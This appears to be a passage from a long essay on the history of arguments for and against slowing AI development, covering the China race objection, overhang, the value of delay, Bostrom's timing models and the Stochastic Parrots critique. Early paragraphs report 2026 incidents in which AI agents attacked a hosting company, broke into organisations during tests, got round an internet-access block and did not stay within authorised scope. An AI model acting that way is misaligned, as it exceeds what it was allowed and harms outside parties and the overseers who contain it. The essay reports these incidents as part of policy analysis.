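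The same announcement contains evidence against the argument. Anthropic had introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, without waiting for anyone else and at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023, and some companies later built similar filters for dangerous biological requests. So a careful company set an example and its rivals followed. But these precautions were fairly easy to take. The harder part of the promise was still untested, because no developer had yet carried out a long pause while its competitors continued.

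### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

A few months later both companies paused some of their work. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for deployment on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

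OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got round a block on internet access on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

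Anthropic did gain some ground on OpenAI in one ranking. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at the top of its index with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broadest pause, so it must have trained the model earlier. The August pause may have delayed OpenAI somewhat, though it still began releasing Astra on 3 September. Anthropic was also one of the companies Alexander had counted as careful, and it had just paused some of its own training.

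Meta, his example of a careless company, also did not behave quite as he expected. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, though Zuckerberg also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

These pauses are a weak test of the disarmament argument. They lasted weeks or covered only part of a company's work, and any advantage to a rival could take months to show. The companies also stopped without being shamed into it, because their own systems had broken into other people's computers, which would worry even a developer unconcerned about extinction. The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks without dropping out of the race, and that Anthropic was still willing to stop alone after dropping its promise to do so.

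One company also copied another's restraint on a small scale. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company, without waiting for others, to letting outside evaluators work inside it. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators delays a company much less than a halt would, so his pledge is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a long halt.

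## The China objection

In 2022, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that China was the biggest problem for any plan to slow AI through regulation. Regulation seemed to address the fear of careless American companies because a law could restrain Facebook as well as OpenAI, but American rules do not apply in China. The Chinese government described leadership in AI as a cornerstone of national security, and Alexander thought it wanted AI for surveillance and for the pride of beating America. In his hypothetical timeline, OpenAI would reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048.

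The objection rests on four premises:

1. A slowdown in the United States or the West would not bind China.
2. China was close enough to take the lead.
3. AGI built in China would be less safe, or would serve worse values.
4. No agreement to slow down together was possible.

The premises about how Chinese developers would respond to Western rules and how far behind they were are empirical, and a good deal of evidence about both existed before ChatGPT. The claim that no agreement was possible is a prediction. The claim about AGI built in China combines a prediction about safety with a value judgment. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion that the West should not slow down follows only if the danger of China winning outweighs any safety benefit from the extra time.

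The China objection depends heavily on how far behind China is. Alexander's dates put China four years behind Facebook and eight behind OpenAI, so both American companies could have slowed down by three years and still finished before China.

### The reach of Western rules

American regulations have no legal force abroad, but they may still have influence there. Alexander observed in the same post that standards set by one government have sometimes become international defaults, and he suggested that government backing might help with AI safety standards.

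Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at FHI who translated Chinese policy documents, found evidence that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point for their own. He wrote in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that they may have seen AI partly as a contest between the two countries, or that the United States may have been able to influence what China did. If they saw a contest, they would have treated American restraint as an opportunity, but if they were following the American example, they might have copied it.

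The best-known example of influence on China is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two professors who advised on China's AI plan called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. If they were right, progress at a Western lab helped start the Chinese effort that people later cited as a reason not to slow Western labs. But slower Western progress would not necessarily have stopped that effort once the money was committed.

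### Chinese AI before ChatGPT

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its AI plan in July 2017, and DigiChina published an English translation, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage.

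The same document shows that China wanted to lead in AI, but it is poor evidence that China was about to do so. China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, and the council claimed that it led in recognising speech and images. But the council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Many of the plan's targets were for industry, such as growing the core AI industry from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in 2030.

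In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China, argued that the ambition should be taken seriously. He wrote that researchers had already made the main discoveries behind deep learning, that success would now depend on applying them, and that China had abundant data, fiercely competitive entrepreneurs and a helpful government. Lee had since become an investor in Chinese AI companies, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic.

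Ding tried to measure the gap. He chose four things that drive AI development, found figures for each country's share of the world total, and averaged them into an "AI Potential Index" running from 0 to 100.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
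| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

By this measure, China had about half of America's capability and led only in data. A senior Baidu executive had argued, much as Lee did, that data would matter most. Ding tested this with his index and reported that China would draw level only if data had more than four times the weight of each other driver, though by his figures it would need a little over five times.

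Ding called the index a first attempt. The number of phone users is a crude substitute for data, and his conference figures came from 2015. The picture could also change quickly. China's share of world funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The index did not measure progress towards AGI. Its most useful entry was probably hardware, where China was furthest behind, because the most capable systems later came to depend on huge numbers of advanced chips. From October 2022, American export controls made this gap harder to close.

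Ding presented his findings to an American congressional commission on relations with China, and in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* he suggested that anxiety over China's plans might be overblown. By contrast, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its 2021 final report that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change.

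The two assessments are compatible, because a country with half its rival's capability can still catch up in ten years. Which one mattered more depended on when a person expected AGI. Someone who expected it in 2040 had to consider where China would be after two more decades of investment. For someone who expected it within five years, the existing American lead was more relevant, and it left room for at least a short slowdown. So the evidence before ChatGPT supported the claim that any Western delay would hand China the lead only fairly weakly, and it better supported a worry about delays lasting decades.

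### Safety and values in a Chinese project

Chinese researchers had little contact with the Western AI safety community. Ding counted more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference, and only one, Andrew Ng of Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. Ng had publicly dismissed the worry about evil AI. The Future of Life Institute's safety grants supported 37 researchers, none of them in China. These numbers may reflect whom Western organisers knew and invited as much as what Chinese researchers cared about.

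Ding also found a real debate inside China. In November 2017 researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government research academy published a book that discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" on AI. At its launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry too much about it, and another lawyer wanted scholars to deal with its problems in advance. The State Council's plan called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and for a system of safety assessment by 2025, though Ding noted that it gave no further details. Someone who read this in 2018 could reasonably have expected a Chinese project to be somewhat less careful than DeepMind, but would have found it harder to compare one with Facebook.

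The worry about values had a firmer basis. In the plan, the State Council expected AI to detect changes in what groups were thinking and to play an "irreplaceable" part in keeping society stable. A commenter on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten later wrote that a dictatorship with advanced AI could use robots for repression instead of soldiers and police, whom it has to pay or inspire, and so could rule without any popular approval. Another reader replied that rulers with so much power would have less need to be cruel, and pointed out that the Communist Party oppresses the average citizen much less now than it did under Mao.

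Grace doubted that foreign values would matter much if alignment succeeded. She thought any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating a wonderful future. Her friends answered that a government might permanently lock in whatever poorly considered values it held at the time. This is a serious reply, but it applies to every government, and how much worse China's would be is a matter of judgment.

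Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends partly on how bad Chinese AGI would be, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that AGI serving American values is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and AGI serving the Chinese government is worth v. Without a slowdown, the risk of catastrophe is 30% and China has a 10% chance of winning. With one, the risk falls to 20% but China's chance of winning rises to 40%. The expected value is 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1v) without the slowdown and 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4v) with it. The two are equal when v is 0.6, so the slowdown makes sense to someone who thinks a future under Chinese AGI would be worth more than 60% of one under American AGI, but not to someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction. The example assumes that both countries would run the same risk of catastrophe. If a Chinese project were less careful, v would have to be higher to justify the slowdown.

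So two people could agree on every measurable fact about China and still disagree about slowing down. The objection is also weaker for people who think alignment is very hard, because most of what they fear would happen whichever country built AGI first. One reader of Alexander's blog preferred American control of AGI to Communist Party control, but preferred either to AGI that nobody controlled.

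### China's own reasons to slow down

Grace argued that a government that understood the danger would not need America's permission or example to be careful. Every rational government should be alarmed by the prospect of losing power to machines whose goals it cannot check. If AI is likely to kill everyone, Chinese leaders who know this have the same reason to stop as anyone else.

Grace gave examples of countries that had held back without a treaty. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or genetic modification, although either might make a country more competitive. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him. She took such cases as evidence that very different cultures often reach similar views about which technologies call for caution.

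Grace also reversed the objection. If the United States would pass laws to reduce the danger but held back only because China would race ahead, she argued, then China was well placed to solve the problem. It could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would accept. Somebody who believed this could try to explain it to people in China. She thought it odd that Americans who claimed to know something vital to every country's interests assumed they could influence only their own.

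As evidence that such conversations were possible, she mentioned that she had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found dealing with them much like dealing with people in the United States. This is modest evidence against the assumption that nobody there would listen. She was describing how the exchanges went and did not claim that the researchers shared Americans' opinions. She also wrote about Asia as a whole rather than China specifically, and people who answer a foreign researcher's email may be unusually open to foreign ideas.

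### Belief and verification

Grace's argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Even a rational government has little reason to give up the benefits of AI if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. She complained that people expect the enemy to believe whatever falsehoods would help it race. But the Chinese government could find the arguments for catastrophic risk unconvincing without deceiving itself, as many Western experts did. The American government had not accepted them either.

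Her reversal runs into the same difficulty. It works only if the United States would accept a Chinese offer, and in 2022 there was no sign that an American government wanted to slow AI and was waiting for China to agree. An American president might also have suspected China of proposing a pause in order to catch up. Another commenter on Alexander's blog suggested that nobody should agree to pause first in exchange for a promise that China would follow later. The commenter thought Chinese scientists who called for safety could be entirely sincere while their government promoted them for its own purposes.

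Even two governments that shared Grace's fears would each want proof that the other had stopped. Inspectors could in principle measure the large amounts of electricity that big data centres use and count their specialised chips. They would find it much harder to tell whether a permitted data centre was training a forbidden system, or whether researchers had found a way to do the same work with fewer chips. Grace included biological weapons in her list of technologies the world had held back. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them, which had no system of inspections, and went on to run an enormous secret programme. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance and that Russia and China would not keep their word.

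These are strong reasons to expect an agreement to be difficult, and Alexander agreed. He wrote that a deal with China sounded really hard, though the laws of physics did not strictly rule it out. When he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than the technical alignment problem, and he conceded the point. The community had spent many years on alignment without knowing whether a solution existed, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the community gave negotiation so much less attention.

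### The effects of talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a different reason to be suspicious of the objection. They argued that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discouraged careful discussion and the sharing of benefits. If the description led to a real race, developers would cut corners on safety and countries would be more likely to come into conflict. Winning the race would concentrate power in the winner's hands. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to describe AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

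The argument doesn't show that China was harmless or far behind. But repeating the China objection in public may help make it true, by convincing officials in each country that the other will never slow down. A similar concern made the community careful about what it said to machine learning researchers.

Alexander later questioned whether AI was a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he asked who had won the race for electricity. Perhaps Thomas Edison did, since he became rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is about as important as electricity, a country that gets it a few years late loses some money. The China objection holds only if AI is powerful enough to give the winner a lasting advantage. AI that powerful is also the kind most likely to be dangerous, which strengthens the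 case for caution as well as speed.

People in effective altruism have since disagreed about their part in spreading the idea of a race. Some recall that colleagues worked to correct exaggerated fears of Chinese progress, especially at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Ding's report partly supports this. He wrote it at FHI and listed the claim that China was winning the AI arms race among the myths he wanted to dispel. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Helen Toner, who later helped lead CSET, for their comments.

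Others remember the argument for beating China as common in the movement just before ChatGPT came out, and some of the policy work fits that memory better. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET and RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of staying ahead of China. Both accounts can be right, because an analyst can believe that China is well behind and also want to keep it there.

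The more alarming view gained support in Washington. Axios (2025) reported that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had earlier heard from Ding, was asking Congress for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach AGI first.

### Safety rules and the American lead

Alexander returned to the subject in late 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race and tried to work out how much safety rules would slow the United States. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years.

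The rules then under discussion would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two non-profits that did similar testing had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. Training OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would be about a thousandth of the total. People at the labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for future demands such as outside audits and devices that report where chips are. An American company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could then train one about 9.8 times the size.

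He also thought some safety rules might help America. Better security at data centres keeps out Chinese spies as well as containing dangerous AI, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. If the United States took safety seriously, people in China who wanted their government to do the same might find it easier to be heard.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes about technology and economics, replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought the cost estimate was much too low. Facebook's legal department makes up about 2.5% of its staff, he wrote, but slows the company down by far more than 2.5%. Alexander answered in a comment on Strange Loop Canon that he had already included this complexity and delay when he raised his estimate tenfold. Neither man had measured the effect; Alexander relied on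 what a few people at the labs had told him, and Krishnan on a comparison with a different kind of company.

They also disagreed about what the Chinese government believed. Alexander thought it did not really expect superintelligence and was content to stay a year or two behind on models while it put AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America could. Krishnan called the government's view unstable, since the Communist Party has often moved huge sums of money quickly once it saw an opportunity. Both writers acknowledged that the head of DeepSeek, one of China's best AI companies, already believed in superintelligence.

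If Alexander is right that the Chinese government does not expect superintelligence, then China is not racing to build it, and America would risk less by slowing down. But the Chinese government would also see no danger that would make it want to sign a treaty.

Krishnan thought the answer depended on which future one expected. He listed five uncertain factors, including how fast AI would improve, how hard alignment was and how quickly China could catch up. Each had four possible levels, giving 1,024 combinations. He concluded that safety rules would be most harmful if AI could rapidly improve itself, the race was close and the rules noticeably slowed companies down. If America had a large lead or progress was slower, there would be time for safety work.

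Alexander's calculation is little help in judging an actual slowdown, because he was defending rules that would hardly slow anyone. One commenter pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on the computing power used to train a model, which would hold companies back more each year as they bought more chips. If the American lead is one to two years, as in Alexander's figures, a six-month halt that China ignored would use up roughly a quarter to a half of it, and a two-year halt would use up all of it. Alexander replied to this sort of worry by noting that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, but a mutual pause would still require getting China to agree.

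### The gap and the dialogue in 2026

In September 2026, Chinese companies still trailed American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading American model, scored 58. The comparison covered only models that anyone can download, so a Chinese company may have had a better one that it kept to itself, as American companies certainly did.

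A gap of about 12 points is hard to convert into time. The highest American score rose by five points in September, so the gap need not mean years. But the best of these Chinese models scored below 53, the score of the American models that led the index at the start of that month. The figures are consistent with the view that China was behind but close enough to benefit from a long American halt. They don't suggest that it would have taken the lead during OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses that summer, which lasted a few weeks.

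The claim that the two governments could not talk about the subject has held up less well. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government, in a statement a day later, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

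Neither government agreed to any slowdown. That same weekend Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. An incident channel requires much less of each side than a halt would, because a government can report an accident without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. The talks could still produce the shared understanding of the danger that Grace thought would make both countries cautious, or they could produce only an exchange of statements.

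## Arguments that delay would do little good or should be saved for later

Some people in the AI safety community doubted that slowing AI down would be worthwhile, even if the leading companies and governments agreed to do it together. They thought the delay would be too short to matter, would make the arrival of AGI more sudden, or would do more good later. Others pointed out that delay also does harm, because people keep dying and the world stays exposed to other dangers in the meantime.

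### Whether a year or two is worth having

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that delay is futile. In *AGI Ruin* he predicted that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the big developers all held back, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment. Removing the deadline would take a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. In another post from 2022 he guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

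Restraint by the leaders could still be worth something even if it bought only a little time. Yudkowsky thought alignment was so dangerous because people had to solve it before a deadline and succeed on the first serious attempt, and he considered either condition terrifying on its own. Someone who believes that should place some value on postponing the deadline.

Grace thought a delay of a year or two could be very valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue, and eight billion people would each have another year to do something useful. Relations between countries change often, so a government that refuses to cooperate now might agree later. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020, and people who had won one year might demand more. She also questioned whether the delay would be that short, since regulation and public distaste often hold technologies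 back for much longer than two years. She suspected that people wrongly treated a temporary delay as equivalent to no delay.

Counting a one-year delay as eight billion person-years overstates its benefit, because hardly anyone works on alignment. But by rough counts, the field grew from about 50 technical researchers in 2020 to about 300 in 2022, so one more year at the 2022 size would have added about as much work as the previous five years combined.

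The argument that delay would be futile holds if alignment research was going nowhere and nothing else could change in the meantime. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about their own research. The second condition is harder to defend, although Grace's counterexample of February 2020 has a weakness. People changed their minds about the pandemic because new evidence kept arriving, but much of the evidence about AI comes from new systems. A halt that prevented new systems might also leave the public unworried.

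### Overhang

If developers stop training larger AI systems while chip makers and researchers carry on, unused hardware and know-how build up, creating an "overhang". When the slowdown ends, developers can use all of it at once, and gradual progress may turn into a dangerous jump.

A toy calculation shows the mechanism. It assumes that the computing power available for training grows fivefold every year and that developers use all of it in their largest training run. A government then freezes the size of the largest run for two years. In the table, the largest run at the start equals 1.

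| Years since the start | No freeze | Freeze ends all at once | Freeze ends in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (freeze ends) | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 56 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 125 |

If the government lifts the freeze all at once, the largest run can immediately grow 25-fold. The freeze delays a run of size 5 by a year, but it doesn't delay runs of size 25 or more. People also lose the chance to learn from the systems in between. If a run of size 25 produces something dangerous, its developers will have to deal with it having never trained anything larger than size 1.

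The jump would be smaller if the freeze also slowed the supply of chips. Companies that couldn't use more chips for training might order fewer, and if available computing power only doubled each year, the jump would be fourfold. The government could also raise the limit in steps. In the last column, it allows a fivefold increase every six months, and developers catch up within a year without a jump larger than fivefold.

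But companies might keep buying chips to run their existing models for customers, then use those chips for training later. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms. If better algorithms doubled what developers got out of each chip every year, the 25-fold jump would have the effect of a 100-fold one. One commenter on Grace's essay tentatively guessed that a ban on training runs above $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would concentrate on algorithms instead of larger runs.

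An overhang can exist without a slowdown. A 2023 LessWrong discussion put the cost of a large language model's final training run at about $40 million, when the biggest technology companies were each worth about $1 trillion. Such a company could have afforded a run 25 times as large, at $1 billion, though one participant doubted that anyone could simply spend that much on computing power. To the extent that money was the only obstacle, companies were already using up an overhang by spending more each year, and a pause would have preserved it.

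Rohin Shah, the DeepMind safety researcher, gave overhang as one of his two main reasons for scepticism about slowing AI. He argued that delay would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over, because computing power and algorithms would both have improved in the meantime. This version of the argument does not require a freeze that ends suddenly, since an AI that appears later would presumably have more computers to run on and get more out of each one. But that is true of any delay, including one that happens because the research is hard. It counts against a slowdown only if better hardware and algorithms help a misaligned AI more than the extra years help the people trying to align or contain it. Shah also thought his own limited time was better spent on alignment techniques than on trying to stop people from building AGI.

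Grace described a related argument that if companies put each advance to use as soon as they can, progress is smoother, no single group gets far ahead, and people know what AI can do. She found this plausible but thought it could easily be wrong, and knew of no decisive analysis. A commenter in a later online discussion observed that the overhang argument requires a side effect of a pause to outweigh its main effect. This happens in the toy calculation, where the freeze does not delay the larger systems, but only if the chip supply keeps growing at full speed and the limit is lifted in a single day.

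### Saving delay for the end

Some people who doubted the value of slowing AI right away wanted to slow it later. According to Grace, they reasoned that if safety research works better on more advanced systems, and a developer can delay for only a limited time, the developer should save the delay until AGI is close. A commenter on her essay preferred to talk about laying the groundwork for slowing down in the future, when time would be most valuable.

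Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developed this idea in most detail. In his model, until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will work. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall": very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old rate. After that, progress becomes very slow. He summarizes the strategy he favors as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in a wide range of his scenarios, the best pause begins when AGI is available but not yet in wide use and lasts from a few months to a few years, and in many of them it is also best to reach AGI sooner.

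This advice depends heavily on the windfall, which Bostrom assumed. It also depends on researchers being able to study AGI safely before they release it. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests in 2026 show that a system can do harm before anyone decides to release it.

It is more doubtful that anyone could still stop at that point. Bostrom found it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause until its lead was gone, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted weeks. If Michael Bess was right, developers might not notice that it was time to pause.

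Saving a pause for later can make sense despite these doubts. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a month of delay near AGI does five times as much good as a month now. If a pause now were certain to happen, saving it would do more good only if the chance of being able to pause later was above 20%. If a pause now had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of a later one would only need to be above 2%. So people who thought an early slowdown was politically hopeless had good reason to prepare for a late one, even if that was unlikely too.

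All this assumes that a pause now uses up the later one. That is roughly true of a company's lead, since a company with a one-year lead that waits six months has six months left. Political support may work differently. Bostrom worried that a premature pause would seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again, and that if calls for a pause went unheeded and no catastrophe followed, the people who made them would lose credibility. Grace hoped that one year of delay would win support for more. A little evidence supports her, since employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 even though nobody had heeded the pause letter of March 2023 and no catastrophe had followed.

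### Exposure to other dangers

Advanced AI might help prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. In 2015, Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what this implied about the speed of AI development. In GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, he used figures from a survey of participants at a 2008 FHI conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI.

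Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. He assumed that advanced AI, if developed safely, would make those other risks negligible. Getting AI a year sooner would then reduce the total risk unless it raised the risk from AI by more than 0.165 points.

He gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research would reduce the risk by 0.125 percentage points, which is less than 0.165, so a year of delay would make extinction slightly more likely overall.

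Beckstead found the overall effect of speeding up AI unclear and did not conclude that anyone should do it. He had little confidence in the survey's figures. He also pointed out that the other risks would not be spread evenly over time. If AI was due in 2050 and some other dangerous technology in 2060, getting AI sooner would not reduce exposure to that technology at all. Paul Christiano had also told him that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, according to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015).

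The result changes quickly as the estimated risk from AI rises. Brian Tomasik, commenting on the post, thought AI was about ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, and said the model therefore still implied that AI should not be sped up. Using the 20% median answer to the first question in Bensinger's 2021 survey has a similar effect. If 20 years of research halved a 20% risk, each year would reduce it by an average of 0.5 percentage points, three times the reduction from shorter exposure. This comparison is rough, because Bensinger's question was not only about extinction, but it may help explain why Grace, writing in 2022, had not heard the argument recently.

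Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, examined the same trade-off and was surprised by how easily a few percent of AI risk could be a rational gamble for humanity. In that model, waiting another year makes sense if the year's safety work improves the odds of surviving AI by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity in that time. With Beckstead's figure for other risks, safety work would need to improve the odds by only about a sixth of a percent a year to justify waiting. The argument against delay therefore works only if safety research is achieving almost nothing, or if the other dangers are much greater than Beckstead's survey suggested.

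### People who would die waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper is mainly about the interests of people alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who would otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with good goals might cure disease and reverse ageing.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. One critic replied that only a few, probably malevolent, people would accept a bargain in which 97% of humanity died so that the rest could live much longer. Bostrom answered that the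 model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that he had built more complicated models because this one leaves out fairness and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives.

In the next model, people can choose when to launch, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk of killing everyone if launched now | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
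|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting makes little sense if safety work progresses very slowly, because people die in the meantime and the risk hardly falls. If it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough.

These waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumed that 2.5% of people die every year, a rate chosen to give people an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but for the next few years the model's rate is about three times too high. With a death rate of 1%, the same formula gives a wait of more than eight years instead of the eight months in the table.

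Bostrom also tried other assumptions. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, although it can favour an earlier one if life afterwards would be much better. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A medical breakthrough without AGI could matter far more. Bostrom wrote that waiting 50 years might make sense if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years. A reader complained that he never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was, even though it would change his conclusions so much.

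The largest assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive now count. If future generations also count, a few decades of delay matter little compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In a note on the forum version of the paper, he said he had left this side of the question for future work that might never get done. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, Bostrom replied that he would not defend its standpoint as the correct one, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

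The argument that concern for people alive now favours speed was available throughout the period, and appears in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book. But many effective altruists gave great weight to future generations, so they could not easily have used it as a public reason for opposing delay. Grace thought it influenced people anyway, and listed the hope of living to see a wonderful future among the less altruistic motives she had come across. By 2020, another supporter of caution had concluded that such hopes explained most of the resistance to postponing AGI.

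Grace doubted that people had to choose between slowing AI and living longer. She thought existing kinds of AI, applied to medicine, might lengthen lives considerably, and that researchers might make faster progress against ageing if they worked on narrow medical systems instead of AGI. If she was right, a slowdown aimed only at AGI would harm people alive now much less than Bostrom's main models imply.

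## Why the community kept apart from AI ethics critics of large language models

While people in the safety community were giving one another reasons not to ask for slower AI, AI ethics researchers were asking for something close to it. Their field studies harms that AI already causes, such as bias, poor working conditions and the concentration of corporate power, and it produced the best-known case in 2020 and 2021 against building ever larger language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* how big was too big, and whether anyone needed larger models at all.

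Bender and her co-authors criticised language models, systems that learn to predict text, including the predecessors of ChatGPT. Their proposal was a slowdown under Grace's broad definition, because it would have moved researchers and money away from the work that led most directly to riskier systems. The safety community's leading institutions did not take it up.

### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

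Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender and her colleagues, began with the growing size of language models. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Switch-C, which Google announced in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion, about 4,600 times as many. The paper also cited Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI, who had found that the computing power used to train the largest AI models grew 300,000-fold in six years, so ethics critics and safety researchers were following the same trend.

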